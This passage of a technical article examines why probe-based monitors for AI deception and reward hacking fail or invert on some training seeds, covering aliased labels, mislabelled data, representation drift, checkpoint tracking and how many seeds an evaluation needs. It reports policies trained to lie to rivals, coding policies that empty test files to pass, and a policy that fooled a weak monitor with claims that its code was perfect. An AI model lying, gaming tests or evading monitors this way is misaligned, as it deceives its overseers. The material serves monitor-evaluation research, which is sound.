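Jayabahu also tried to change a model's answers by adding each probe's direction to its activations. When a Gemma model was instructed to lie and the bit was 1, its share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction, depending on the size and sign of the addition. With the direction fitted on both kinds of trial, the range was only 37% to 52%. This suggests that the ally-fitted direction has more to do with choosing an answer. But as Jayabahu notes, pushing every answer towards 1 could produce the same pattern whether or not the model normally uses that signal, so the experiment doesn't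 settle what the probe measures.

### A second inversion, from a different pair of labels

The same problem can arise with labels that have nothing to do with lying. In another version of the game, the prompt gives two quantities and a rule for setting the bit, such as "the bit is 1 if queue P holds more items than queue Q". If every example used to fit the probe has a "more than" rule, the bit always matches which quantity is larger, and the probe can predict it without using the rule.

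Jayabahu fitted a probe on such examples from an instructed Gemma model, then reversed the rule to "fewer than". At layers 16 and 20, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 on new examples with the original rule and 0.000 with the reversed rule. By layer 28, the reversed-rule AUROC was 0.939. The earlier layers contained the larger-quantity signal but apparently had not yet combined it with the rule, because probes fitted on both rules were at chance at layer 16.

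After adding examples where the intended and wrong labels differ, a new probe should find the intended label if the activations contain a linear signal for it. If they don't, the misleadingly good validation score will fall towards 0.5, which at least reveals the problem.

### How far the result extends

These experiments all use one family of games with single-token answers. In the main version the prompt states the bit, so the perfect scores could come from a copy of the prompt still present in the activations rather than from anything like a belief. The version with two quantities is some evidence against simple copying, because its prompt never states the bit and the probe fitted on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 by layer 24. But that model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time, and three attempts at reward training failed to produce a policy that reliably lied to rivals and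 told allies the truth about a bit it had to work out.

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had more examples, 700 compared with about 350 for the probe fitted only on ally trials. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than from separating the labels. But more ally trials alone could not have resolved the ambiguity, because the labels agree on all of them.

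The repair requires rival trials labelled with the truth. A team that has never caught its policy deceiving anyone may have no such trials, and the paper offers no way to identify a truth probe without them.

The paper also does not show that perfect aliasing caused anyone else's result. Jayabahu cites two other below-chance figures, the 0.374 from Natarajan and colleagues and a mean of 0.376 in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), but does not claim to explain either. The second comes from four models after reinforcement learning on code and has a standard deviation of 0.261, so the individual values must have varied widely.

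In a close precedent outside deception, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found, according to Jayabahu, that a truth probe fitted only on affirmative statements picks up a mixture of truth and grammatical polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). Adding negated statements to the fitting data separated the two.

### When the fitting labels are wrong

A monitor can also learn the wrong label because its training labels are wrong. Jiang and colleagues initially saved effort by not sending every coding attempt to their judge. They skipped attempts with fewer than 20 characters of solution code, among others, and labeled any skipped attempt that failed the visible tests as honest. But in some of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution.

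The researchers found this by judging a random sample of 1,000 skipped attempts from the setting where the model could edit the tests. The sample contained 104 shortcuts, 99 of them of this kind. They then judged all 4,292 similar attempts and found that 95.5% were shortcuts. The correction raised the number of shortcuts in this setting's training data from 7,753 to 11,003, so about 30% of the real shortcuts had been labelled honest.

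This mistake explains the two low AUROCs on emptied test files mentioned earlier. The ensemble of linear classifiers scored 0.16, and a probe that read the model's activations after a question about its truthfulness scored 0.20. The third detector, which averages the eight highest token scores, did much better with the same faulty labels, so the labels weren't the only cause of the low scores. After the researchers refitted the detectors on corrected labels, all of them scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the newly labelled shortcuts.

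An error like this could look like a failure on one policy seed. Suppose four policies learn to hard-code the expected outputs and a fifth learns to empty the test file. The faulty ensemble could rank the first four correctly and the fifth backwards, because only the fifth exposes a gap in the labels.

Correct labels for the wrong target can have the same effect. The same researchers found that detectors fitted to successful hacks often ranked attempted hacks backwards. Another possible explanation was that the detectors had seen too few examples of tampering with tests, since 97.6% of the successful hacks in the fitting data came from the setting with read-only tests.

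To check for a wrong label, Jiang and colleagues refitted the truthfulness-question probe using only attempts with editable tests. When the positives were 294 successful hacks, the probe detected attempted hacks with an AUROC of 0.177. The AUROC was 0.990 when the positives were 294 attempted hacks from the same problems, whether or not they succeeded. Since the problems and the number of positives were matched, the difference came from the choice of label.

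The first probe ranked hacks above honest solutions with an AUROC of 0.930 among attempts that passed the visible test, but only 0.158 among attempts that failed it. Removing failed hacks from its negative examples raised its overall AUROC to 0.648, which is still poor. The linear detector that read activations during code generation had a milder version of the problem. Its AUROC was 0.435 with successful hacks as positives and 0.941 with the matched attempts.

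### The rival explanation: narrow fitting data

Probes can also fail because the examples used to fit them are too similar to one another. Kumar (2026) argues in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that this explains much of their fragility. Four Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give false answers. Linear probes fitted to tell the two conditions apart had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out questions.

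Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, robotic or sarcastic, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each. On the largest model, the mean AUROC fell to 0.485. Individual styles ranged from 0.429 to 0.544, so the probe mostly fell to roughly chance, with little evidence of inversion. Kumar attributes this to the original probe relying on incidental features of the model's normal style, which larger models erase because they follow style instructions well enough.

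The proposed repair was to add four of the styles to the fitting data. At layer 34, this raised the probe's average AUROC on the four left-out styles by 0.062, from 0.921 to 0.983. The original probe, which read layer 27, averaged 0.485 on the same four styles, so most of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983 did not come from adding styles. The smaller 4B model showed a similar gain of 0.063, from 0.916 to 0.979.

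This evidence supports fitting probes on varied data, but it also suggests trying other layers before concluding that a probe needs more data. It is weaker support for Kumar's claim that narrow training data fully explains why the larger models' probes were more fragile.

Kumar found clear inversions after fitting probes on the factual questions and testing them on a different kind of deception, MASK examples where the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. The AUROC was 0.217 on the 1B model, 0.215 on the 4B, 0.753 on the 12B and 0.147 on the 27B. The same method inverted on three models and worked moderately well on the 12B. These are separately trained models of different sizes, and each probe used a different layer, so the difference can't be attributed to a seed. But it shows that the direction of a transferred score can vary between models.

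Kumar attributes these failures to different kinds of deception having different directions in the activations, and reports that refitting at the target layer didn't help on average. The starting condition of the refitting check should reproduce the original transfer scores, but on the 27B model it averages 0.602, while the six original scores average 0.418.

The aliasing and narrow-data explanations overlap, since perfect aliasing is itself a gap in the fitting data, but they differ in which new examples should help. If a probe relies on style, adding other styles should help, even if all the new examples come from allies. If it can't distinguish the true bit from the prescribed answer, more ally trials won't help, whatever their style, because only trials in which the two labels differ can resolve the ambiguity.

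Kumar's data contain such cases. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite its instruction. The probes separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both groups on the two models tested. Kumar acknowledges that the probes detect the instruction to deceive, not whether the answer is false. Adding styles wouldn't change this, because the labels used to fit the probes would still follow the instruction.

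### Scoring every seed on cases where the labels disagree

To check whether the monitor learned the wrong label, the team should first list what else could have separated the fitting examples. For a coding monitor, candidates include passing the visible test, editing the test file and writing a very short solution. For a deception monitor, they include the instruction in the prompt, the prescribed answer and the style of the reply. The team should then find or build cases where the candidate labels disagree, and score every seed on them.

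Suppose the intended label is "took a shortcut" and the suspected one is "passed the visible test". The two labels disagree only on failed shortcuts and honest passes, so these are the informative cases. On this subset, the monitor's AUROCs for the two labels again sum to one. If the monitor ranks failed shortcuts above honest passes, its score follows the intended label on these cases; if it ranks them below, its score follows passing or something correlated with passing. The team needs enough cases of each kind, as it would for any other AUROC.

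If a policy rarely produces failed hacks or honest successes, the team can create some by editing successful hacks so that they fail, and by choosing easy problems that the policy solves honestly. For an activation monitor, the team would then run the edited attempts through the policy to get new activations. Natural cases are better where they exist, because a policy may process edited text differently from its own output.

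Comparing the seeds tests whether the wrong label explains the outlier. If the scores follow the intended label on four seeds and the suspected one on the fifth, the wrong-label explanation has strong support. The team can then add some of the cases where the two labels disagree to the fitting data, refit the monitor, and test it on held-out cases of disagreement. If the scores follow the suspected label on all five seeds, the monitor never detected the intended label, and the fifth policy may just have been the first to produce many cases where the labels disagree. If the fifth seed's scores follow the intended label on these cases, the team should try another candidate label or look for another cause.

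For monitors fitted on honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the instruction matches the behaviour. Suppose half the trials carry each instruction, and the deceptive one always calls for a lie. If the model lies at rate *h* under the honest instruction and *d* under the deceptive one, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on a fraction

½[(1 − *h*) + *d*]

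of the trials. Under one deceptive instruction, Gemma-2-9B never lied when told to be honest and always lied when told to deceive, so the labels agreed on every trial. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, which gives 78.5% agreement and leaves plenty of cases to test.

A direct test compares lies with truthful answers given under the same deceptive instruction. Jayabahu did this on Gemma-2-9B with probes fitted to detect the instruction, leaving out one of its five wordings each time. Only two of the held-out wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers. At the final layer, the AUROC for ranking lies above truthful answers was 0.607 on one wording and 0.080 on the other. Neither probe was a reliable lie detector, though the reversal could have come from either the test wording or the fitting data, since both changed.

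This test needs trials in which the model doesn't follow the instruction to deceive, and some models may not produce any. Qwen2.5-14B followed the instruction in all 1,490 relevant trials, so Jayabahu couldn't run the test on it. A weaker instruction can produce the missing trials. When the wording only hinted at deception, the same model lied 55.3% of the time. However, changing the wording can also change the activations that the probe reads.

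## Following the monitor's score through the policy's training

A policy changes throughout training, so a monitor's AUROC depends on which checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) the team scores. If the monitor will eventually invert on all three runs but has inverted on only one when the team measures it, the runs can look like two successes and one failure. To detect this, the team has to score several checkpoints from every run.

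AUROC adds to the difficulty because it can hide a steady change for a long time and then fall suddenly. In the earlier model of a probe's score, a truth signal contributes *A* and a prescribed-answer signal contributes *B*, and the AUROC on rival trials is Φ((*A* − *B*)/√2). Suppose training lowers *A* − *B* by 2 from each checkpoint to the next. The numbers are invented:

| Checkpoint | *A* − *B* | AUROC |
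|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.079 |
| 6 | −4 | 0.002 |
| 7 | −6 | 0.000 |

The AUROC barely moves between the first two checkpoints, then drops from 0.921 to 0.079 over the next few. Suppose two other seeds follow the same path three checkpoints later. A team that measured all three seeds at checkpoint 5 would get 0.079, 0.998 and 0.998, and would probably look for a fault in the first seed. At checkpoint 8, all three would be below 0.1.

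### Three runs of one Llama model

Something similar happened when Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B by reward from three seeds and scored the policies throughout training with a truth probe fitted on ally conversations. The scoring used 41 checkpoints for seed 0 and 36 each for seeds 1 and 2. In all three runs, the probe's final-layer AUROC on rival conversations started at 1.000 and ended near zero.

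The AUROC stayed at 1.000 while the share of rival trials on which the policy lied rose from a few percent to at least 90%. Even a policy that lied to rivals 53% of the time had an AUROC of 1.000. After that the seeds diverged:

| Seed | Deception rate at the first AUROC below 1.000 | Highest reported deception rate with an AUROC of 1.000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | not stated |
| 1 | 98.6% | 98.1% |
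| 2 | 96.9% | 98.4% |

On seed 0, the AUROC was 0.828 at a deception rate of 95.9% and 0.372 at 96.4%, and it later fell to 0.000. Picking one checkpoint per seed with a deception rate between 96% and 99% could give AUROCs of 0.372, 1.000 and 1.000. These checkpoints are matched by deception rate rather than training step, so they don't show which seed inverted first.

On seeds 1 and 2, the monitor's AUROC went from its first drop to below 0.1 in two checkpoints, so a team that saved only a few checkpoints could easily miss the fall. The deception rate can't fully explain the fall, because on seed 2 the AUROC was still 1.000 at one checkpoint where the policy lied 98.4% of the time, but had dropped at another where it lied slightly less often.

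This variation between seeds may disappear by the end of training. In a simpler version of the game, where the policy answers with the bit itself, Jayabahu trained seven models by reward with three seeds each. All 21 finished policies lied on every rival trial, and the final-layer AUROC was 0.000 for every policy.

Jayabahu probably refitted the probe at every checkpoint, since the paper's list of results that reuse a saved probe doesn't include these runs. A probe frozen at the start of training might have given a different curve.

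### Choosing a layer

The same three runs looked much more stable in the middle of the network. At each checkpoint, Jayabahu also found the layer where the ally-fitted probe was most accurate on held-out ally trials, which was always between layers 11 and 14 of 32. At that layer, the probe classified the true bit correctly on at least 86% of rival trials at every checkpoint. On seed 0, it classified every rival trial correctly at all 41 checkpoints, including those where the final-layer AUROC was zero.

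Accuracy depends on a threshold and AUROC does not, but when the two bits are equally common, a high accuracy rules out an inversion. Suppose a fraction *p* of the trials with bit 1 score above the threshold and a fraction *q* of the trials with bit 0 score below it. Any pair with one trial from each of these groups is in the right order, so the AUROC is at least *pq*. An accuracy of 0.86 means that *p* and *q* average 0.86. Their product is smallest when one is 1 and the other is 0.72, so the AUROC is at least 0.72.

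A monitor that read layer 13 would therefore have seemed reliable on all three seeds, while one that read the last layer would have failed on one seed before the others. This is another reason to check every layer when a monitor inverts on one seed.

Jayabahu's way of picking the layer needs no labelled lies, so it can be used on a policy that nobody has caught deceiving. However, many layers can tie at perfect accuracy on ally trials, and the rule then gives no way to choose between a middle layer and the last one. The range of safe layers can also be narrow. On another reward-trained Llama policy, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly only at layers 10 to 13, and its AUROC was 0.000 by layer 18. On a Qwen2.5-14B policy, the ally-fitted probe was still perfect at layer 24 of 48, but its AUROC reached 0.000 at layer 40.

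Moving the probe too early in the network causes a different problem, because the model may not yet have computed what the probe is meant to detect, as in the earlier game with two quantities.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also found that layers can develop differently, this time during pretraining. Its probes decode which of several tasks the prompt has assigned to a named entity. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the gap in probe accuracy between the best layer and the last layer grew steadily to 0.317. The researchers also discarded an older analysis because it had used test accuracy to choose the best layer. A team that tries every layer on the outlying seed and reports the best one would make the same mistake, so it should choose the layer on separate validation data.

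### Lying rate and confidence as predictors

Jayabahu tried two simple behavioural measures to predict when a probe will invert, and neither worked across models.

The first was the deception rate, but it fails on the Mistral model described earlier. That model lied to every rival, yet its probe did not invert.

The second measure was the entropy of the model's answer, averaged over rival trials. Entropy is low when the model is confident. If confident lying caused inversion, the models with the lowest entropy should invert. But the Mistral model's entropy was 0.252, lower than the 0.283 of a Llama model whose refitted probe scored 0.080.

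Entropy was no better at predicting inversion within Llama. Over five increasingly strict instructions to deceive rivals, entropy fell steadily from 0.490 to 0.283, while the refitted probe's AUROC went from 1.000 to 0.790, 0.998, 1.000 and finally 0.080. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with Mistral, because the frozen probe scored at least 0.986 wherever Jayabahu tested it on these instructions, so with the probe held fixed there was no inversion to predict.

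Policies that have already inverted are reliably honest to allies and reliably lie to rivals, as described earlier. This pattern doesn't explain why the monitor's score began to fall at a lower deception rate on seed 0 than on seed 1.

### Drift in the internal representation

Perfect aliasing is one possible change inside the policy. Another is representation drift, in which training changes how the activations encode information without removing it. A frozen probe then reads a direction that no longer carries the same signal. Drift can happen even if the policy isn't lying and the labels used to fit the probe are unambiguous.

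The mean AUROC of 0.376 from *The Obfuscation Atlas* may be an example of training inverting a probe. Jayabahu reports that it comes from off-domain tests after training that never optimized against the probe, and that probes for the training domain remained effective. If the standard deviation of 0.261 is the spread across the four models, training didn't invert the probe on all of them. Four values below 0.5 with this mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.25, so at least one model must have scored above 0.5.

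The clearest evidence that information can survive drift comes from small models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to about chance within 1,500 further training steps on every seed. Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of each model and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) between the two sets of activations. Fitting the map needed no labels, and applying it restored the probe's original performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the activations had also stretched or skewed.

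Training can also remove information from a model's activations. When Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to another network's reconstruction of them, even newly fitted probes lost accuracy.

Duan tested a similar label-free repair on models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and it restored all 111 degraded monitors that needed repair. A team could try it on an outlying policy by running the same text through that policy and the original model, then fitting the map. If the frozen probe works again, the policy's representation had changed. The repair wouldn't show why training changed the representation, and the team would still need some labelled cases to check the ranking.

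Drift may also be stronger near the output. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures it with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The dictionaries stayed fixed while reinforcement learning changed the model. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. The overlap between the features active before and during training declined smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. As in the invented table, a smooth change like this is compatible with a sudden fall in AUROC.

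Duan's results don't favour middle layers, although these again seem to. Fine-tuning with small adapters weakened frozen probes at most depths, and adapters trained on top of a quantized model did the most damage around the middle. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for personal-information probes, but only 8% for probes that separate safe requests from similar-looking unsafe ones. No layer is safe by default, so the team has to measure drift for its own monitor.

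### Scoring the policy's text with the original model

A frozen probe on a policy's activations can fail because the policy now writes different text, or because it represents the same text differently. To find out which, the team can run the policy's text through a copy of the model saved before training and apply the probe to those activations. If the AUROC is still low, the change in text caused the failure. If the AUROC recovers, the policy's representation has changed.

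The reverse test keeps the text fixed and changes the weights. The team runs labelled text from before training through the new policy. Together, the two tests fill a table of four AUROCs. In this invented example, nearly all of the loss comes from the text:

| | Read by the original model | Read by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Text from before training | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Text from the trained policy | 0.55 | 0.53 |

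With drift alone, the left column would be high and the right column low.

A run on short Python exercises shows how a policy's text can degrade a monitor. Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward for passing the visible test, minus a suspicion score assigned by a weak language-model monitor. The policy began to claim, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect. A stronger monitor not used in training still gave hacks high suspicion scores, but it began to give honest solutions higher scores too, probably because they contained the same suspicious claims. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810.

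The gap between the average scores of hacks and honest solutions fell from 3.75 to 1.25 standard deviations. An AUROC curve would show the decline but not which group had moved, so a reader might wrongly assume that the hacks had started to look honest. Plotting each group's average score separately would prevent this mistake.

The same run included linear probes that read the policy's text through an unchanged copy of the original model. They lost all ability to separate hacks from honest solutions because they came to score both as suspicious. This is only one run, but since the model producing the activations never changed, it shows that a probe can collapse without representation drift.

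In Jayabahu's three Llama runs, by contrast, changes in the policy's text can't have caused the inversions. The probe reads the prompt before the policy writes anything, so an unchanged copy of Llama would produce the same activations at every checkpoint. The inversions must come from the changed weights, which altered both the activations and the probes fitted to them. Drift and perfect aliasing could both be involved, since training may have strengthened the prescribed-answer signal until a probe fitted on ally trials tracked that signal instead of the truth.

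If the original model's reading still works on the outlying seed, the team could use it as the monitor. That means running a second model over every output, which loses much of the compute saving that makes probes attractive. It also misses anything the policy computes that doesn't appear in its text.

### What to save and what to plot

The team should save the original model and regular checkpoints from every seed. Around 40 per run was enough for Jayabahu to catch the falls in the monitor's score, though two of the falls took only two checkpoints. Saving more often makes sense once the misbehaviour rate passes about 90%, or whenever it changes quickly. If the policy is a small adapter on a fixed model, as in these runs, the extra checkpoints take up little space.

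Teams often discover an outlier after deleting everything except the final policies. They can then continue training the normal seeds with the same settings. If those seeds also invert, the outlier was probably just further along. Rerunning the outlier from the beginning is less reliable, because two runs with the same seed can still differ.

The team should run every checkpoint on the same prompts. For a coding policy, the team also needs a fixed set of labelled attempts. The policy may produce almost no hacks early in training and almost no honest solutions late in training, which would make the AUROC on its own attempts noisy at both ends of the curve. Jayabahu's game avoids this problem because the true bit stays balanced whatever the policy does.

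For each seed, the team should plot the misbehaviour rate, split by the true label where possible. For each seed and several layers, it should also plot:

- the average score of the bad cases and of the good cases, as separate lines;
- the frozen probe's AUROC on the policy's own activations;
- the frozen probe's AUROC when the original model reads the same text;
- the AUROC of a probe refitted at each checkpoint on the same kind of data as the original probe;
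- the AUROC of a probe refitted on data that includes cases where the candidate labels disagree.

It helps to plot each seed's curve against the training step and again against the misbehaviour rate. If the curves line up only in the second plot, the runs are changing in the same way at different speeds. If only the outlier's curve falls, even after the other runs train for longer, that run has probably learned something different.

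The AUROC curves can then help to separate the causes:

| Cause | Frozen probe, policy's activations | Frozen probe, original model | Refitted on the same kind of data | Refitted with disagreeing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text changed | falls | falls | may recover | may recover |
| The representation drifted | falls | stays high | recovers | recovers |
| Changed activations lead the fit to the wrong label | may fall | stays high | falls below 0.5 | recovers |
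| The signal left this layer | falls | stays high | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |

The third row assumes that the two labels disagree on the test cases. It also covers only a label problem that begins when the activations change. If the monitor learned the wrong label from the start and a new behaviour, such as emptying the test file, exposes the error, the original model's reading will also fall, as in the first row.

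Real curves may fall between these patterns. In the coding run from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting recovered only about half of what the frozen probe had lost. The model's own accuracy at recalling the same information, with ten items in the prompt, also fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. Drift alone would not have lowered the refitted probe's performance, so something else probably changed too.

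## Choosing the number of seeds and reporting an outlier

Tracing an inversion to its cause explains one run but doesn't show how often other policies would have the same problem. Estimating that rate requires training policies with more seeds, and for rare failures, more seeds than most teams have the budget to run.

### How a few seeds can miss a rare failure

Suppose a monitor fails on a fraction *p* of all policy seeds. If the seeds are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* seeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the monitor fails on a tenth of seeds, that chance is 73% for three seeds, 59% for five and 35% for ten. At that rate, a team needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

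The same formula limits what a clean result can prove. If none of *n* seeds fails, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives the last column:

| Policy seeds | All look fine if 10% fail | All look fine if 20% fail | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 45% |
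| 10 | 35% | 11% | 26% |
| 29 | 5% | 0.2% | 10% |

Five clean seeds are compatible with a monitor that fails on 45% of policies. A claim that the failure rate is below 5% requires 59 clean seeds.

Estimating a failure rate from a single failure is just as hard. One failure in five, as in the invented example, gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the share of policies on which the monitor fails.

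These limits apply to published claims of stability. *Hybrid Neural World Models* retrained each network with three seeds and found that no seed reversed a conclusion. For any one physical system, three runs without a reversal rule out only failure rates above 63%. The paper's 54 combinations of system and test condition add little evidence, because many of them reuse the same three networks.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, many times on 2,000 examples from HaluEval-QA, a collection of correct and made-up answers. The seed determined which examples each run drew from a fixed pool, their order, the initial values of the new weights, and the dropout. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required score, and several were near chance. Almost no runs scored near the mean, which lies between the two groups.

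The paper proposes replacing the mean with a failure-rate claim, which puts an upper limit on the probability that a new run will miss a chosen threshold on chosen test data. A team making this claim has to specify the threshold, the test data and what the seed changes, so readers can dispute each choice.

### How many seeds a comparison of averages needs

A team that wants to compare two monitors' average AUROCs can use a standard formula. If *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the monitors across seeds, and Δ is the smallest average difference worth detecting, the number of paired seeds is about

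*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *s*² / Δ² ≈ 7.85 *s*² / Δ²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level. Halving Δ quadruples the number of seeds needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating *s* from a small pilot of, say, ten seeds.

The number also depends heavily on what the team measures. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of game-playing agent on the same 30 seeds, one with memory and one without. Each agent had to find and pick up a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a small grid world where it could see only the cells in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca then replayed every saved checkpoint three more times, to separate real differences between runs from luck in the test episodes. With one evaluation per run, these are the paired seeds needed to detect a difference between the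 two kinds of agent:

| Measure | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the end of training | 43 | 11 | 3 |
| Average success over training | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of runs that acquired the task | 369 | 93 | 24 |

The paper calls the second measure "validation AUC", meaning the area under the learning curve, which is unrelated to AUROC. This measure requires few seeds because averaging over the whole curve removes much of the noise, but it combines the speed of learning and the final performance in one number.

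The third measure needs so many seeds because it reduces each run to yes or no. A run counted as having acquired the task if two consecutive validation scores passed a bar of at least 75%. About 76% of the variation in this verdict came from chance in the validation episodes, and replaying the same checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory.

A team that classifies each seed as "monitor works" or "monitor fails" has the same problem when AUROCs lie near the cutoff. Testing saved policies on new episodes can help, and takes much less compute than training more policies. With three evaluations per run, the number of seeds needed for the yes-or-no verdict fell from 93 to 46. The number needed for final success fell only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation in final success between runs was real.

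The formula also fails if the pilot misses a rare bad seed. Suppose a team wants to detect an AUROC difference of 0.05 between the monitor in the invented example and a second monitor whose AUROC never changes. A pilot on seeds 1 to 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.013, for which the formula requires only one seed. Adding seed 5 raises the standard deviation to 0.37 and the required number of seeds to 439. Neither number is useful for a monitor that usually works but occasionally inverts.

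Five seeds are few even for simple questions. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 tampering detectors on a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium test loop, with five seeds each. On the sodium loop, the least stable detector's AUROC had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.071 on average and 0.203 in the worst case. Six other detectors had the same AUROC on every seed to four decimal places.

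Blakely concludes that five seeds can show that a detector varies but can't show that it is stable. This is right for detectors that make random choices during training. But four of the six detectors that didn't vary across seeds have no random step, so their stability follows from their design.

Blakely also notes that with five paired results, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a Wilcoxon test (a rank-based test) is 0.0625. So even if one monitor beats another on all five seeds, the difference won't be significant at the 5% level.

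### A headline result from one draw

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) retract an earlier result that came from too few runs. They were fine-tuning an agent that operates websites from screenshots. On a job site, the agent wrongly treated a filter for remote jobs as already on and never clicked it. In an earlier draft, they reported that the trained agent made the right click in 0 of 14 cases and concluded that changing the model's weights could not fix the error.

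They then repeated the training with five seeds and tested each agent on new screenshots. The agents clicked correctly on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of them. The original result of 0% was one draw from a very wide distribution. Two runs with the same configuration gave 5% and then 86%.

With ten runs, the results seemed to form two groups, one near 9% and the other near 80%. A test for two groups gave a p-value of 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten, so even ten runs leave some doubt. Sahu and Pandey estimate that telling apart two tasks with success rates 18 points apart would take about 46 seeds per task when results vary this much.

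The seed explained at most 10% of the variance in any of the three tasks the researchers analysed. On the least reliable task, the batch of training examples explained 48%. When they drew smaller samples from a single batch instead of collecting new batches, the standard deviation halved and none of 24 runs scored below 10%, compared with 3 of 10 runs on independent batches. A team that wants to know how the next policy might turn out should therefore redraw everything that a new training run would, not just change the seed.

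### Reporting the best seed

Choosing the best of several seeds inflates a result even when all the seeds are equally good, because the best score is partly luck. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the mean raised AUROC by 0.045 on average, and AUROC rose on 92% of datasets. In the random forest experiment mentioned earlier, the gain was only 0.016 for ten seeds and grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of seeds.

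The inflation is worst on small datasets. It averaged 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000, though the last figure comes from a different group of datasets. All the datasets were ordinary tables, so the exact numbers may not apply to monitors. But a monitor tested on a few dozen hacks is at the small end of this range, where the risk is greatest.

Reporting the best of only three seeds is enough to raise a score noticeably. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) found that doing so instead of reporting the mean added 2.57 points for detectors of abnormal graphs, such as unusual molecules. The gain over the median seed was smaller for Kramár and colleagues' probes, at 0.007 to 0.014 depending on the architecture.

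Selecting the best run is legitimate if the team will use that run and measures it again on data that played no part in the choice. The new measurement describes that run and not a typical one.

Some respected summaries also hide a bad seed. Reveron-Fonseca reports the interquartile mean, as do Sahu and Pandey. This measure drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs before averaging. With five runs, common software drops the lowest and highest run, so the invented example would score 0.95. Sahu and Pandey's ten runs had an interquartile mean of 0.56, which is between the two groups and typical of neither.

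### When a team may exclude a seed

Dropping seed 5 from the invented example would raise the mean AUROC from 0.79 to 0.955 and cut the standard deviation from 0.37 to 0.013. The monitor would then appear excellent, with no known failures.

A team may exclude a seed only by a rule it fixed beforehand, and that rule must depend on the policy's behaviour, not the monitor's score. For example, it could exclude any policy that passes the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems, which is how Jiang and colleagues defined a collapsed policy. Nobody would deploy such a policy, so excluding it doesn't hide a failure that users would encounter. Excluding seeds with an AUROC below 0.5 would remove the failures the experiment should count.

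*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) is a good example to follow. It trained eight small language models that differed only in initial weights and data order, to study how easily a person can read a network's workings from its weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Five of the models reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

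The paper excluded those three on perplexity alone, before calculating any measure of readability. It still lists all eight models, because broken models can look misleadingly readable. Similarly, a monitor could look better than it is if, for instance, a collapsed policy's honest attempts were all empty files, which any detector could tell from hacks.

If a team thinks of a sensible rule only after seeing the outlier, it should apply the rule to every seed, report the results with and without it, and say when it chose the rule. Training more policies can test whether the monitor also fails on other policies that meet the rule.

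### Contrary seeds and uninformative seeds

A contrary seed is evidence against the claim that the monitor works. An uninformative seed can't support or contradict the claim, usually because it has too few cases of one kind.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, applied this distinction to language models that flag unusual days in workplace activity logs. An explanation of a flag names internal features of the model, and Angdembay tested it by removing those features and comparing the effect with that of a control edit. The main finding was that a small change in how the control is chosen can erase the difference between the two effects. Angdembay decided before seeing the outcomes that checking this on individual cases would require at least ten with a measurable difference.

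Of three more detectors trained from new seeds, the one from seed 44 replicated the finding. Seeds 43 and 45 had only three to nine measurable cases, so Angdembay counts them as uninformative rather than as evidence against the finding. A declared rule had already returned an "inconsistent" verdict on an earlier sample, where most individual cases were not fragile, so the uninformative category wasn't just a way to avoid reporting negative results. Still, only one of the three new detectors provided an informative test of the finding.

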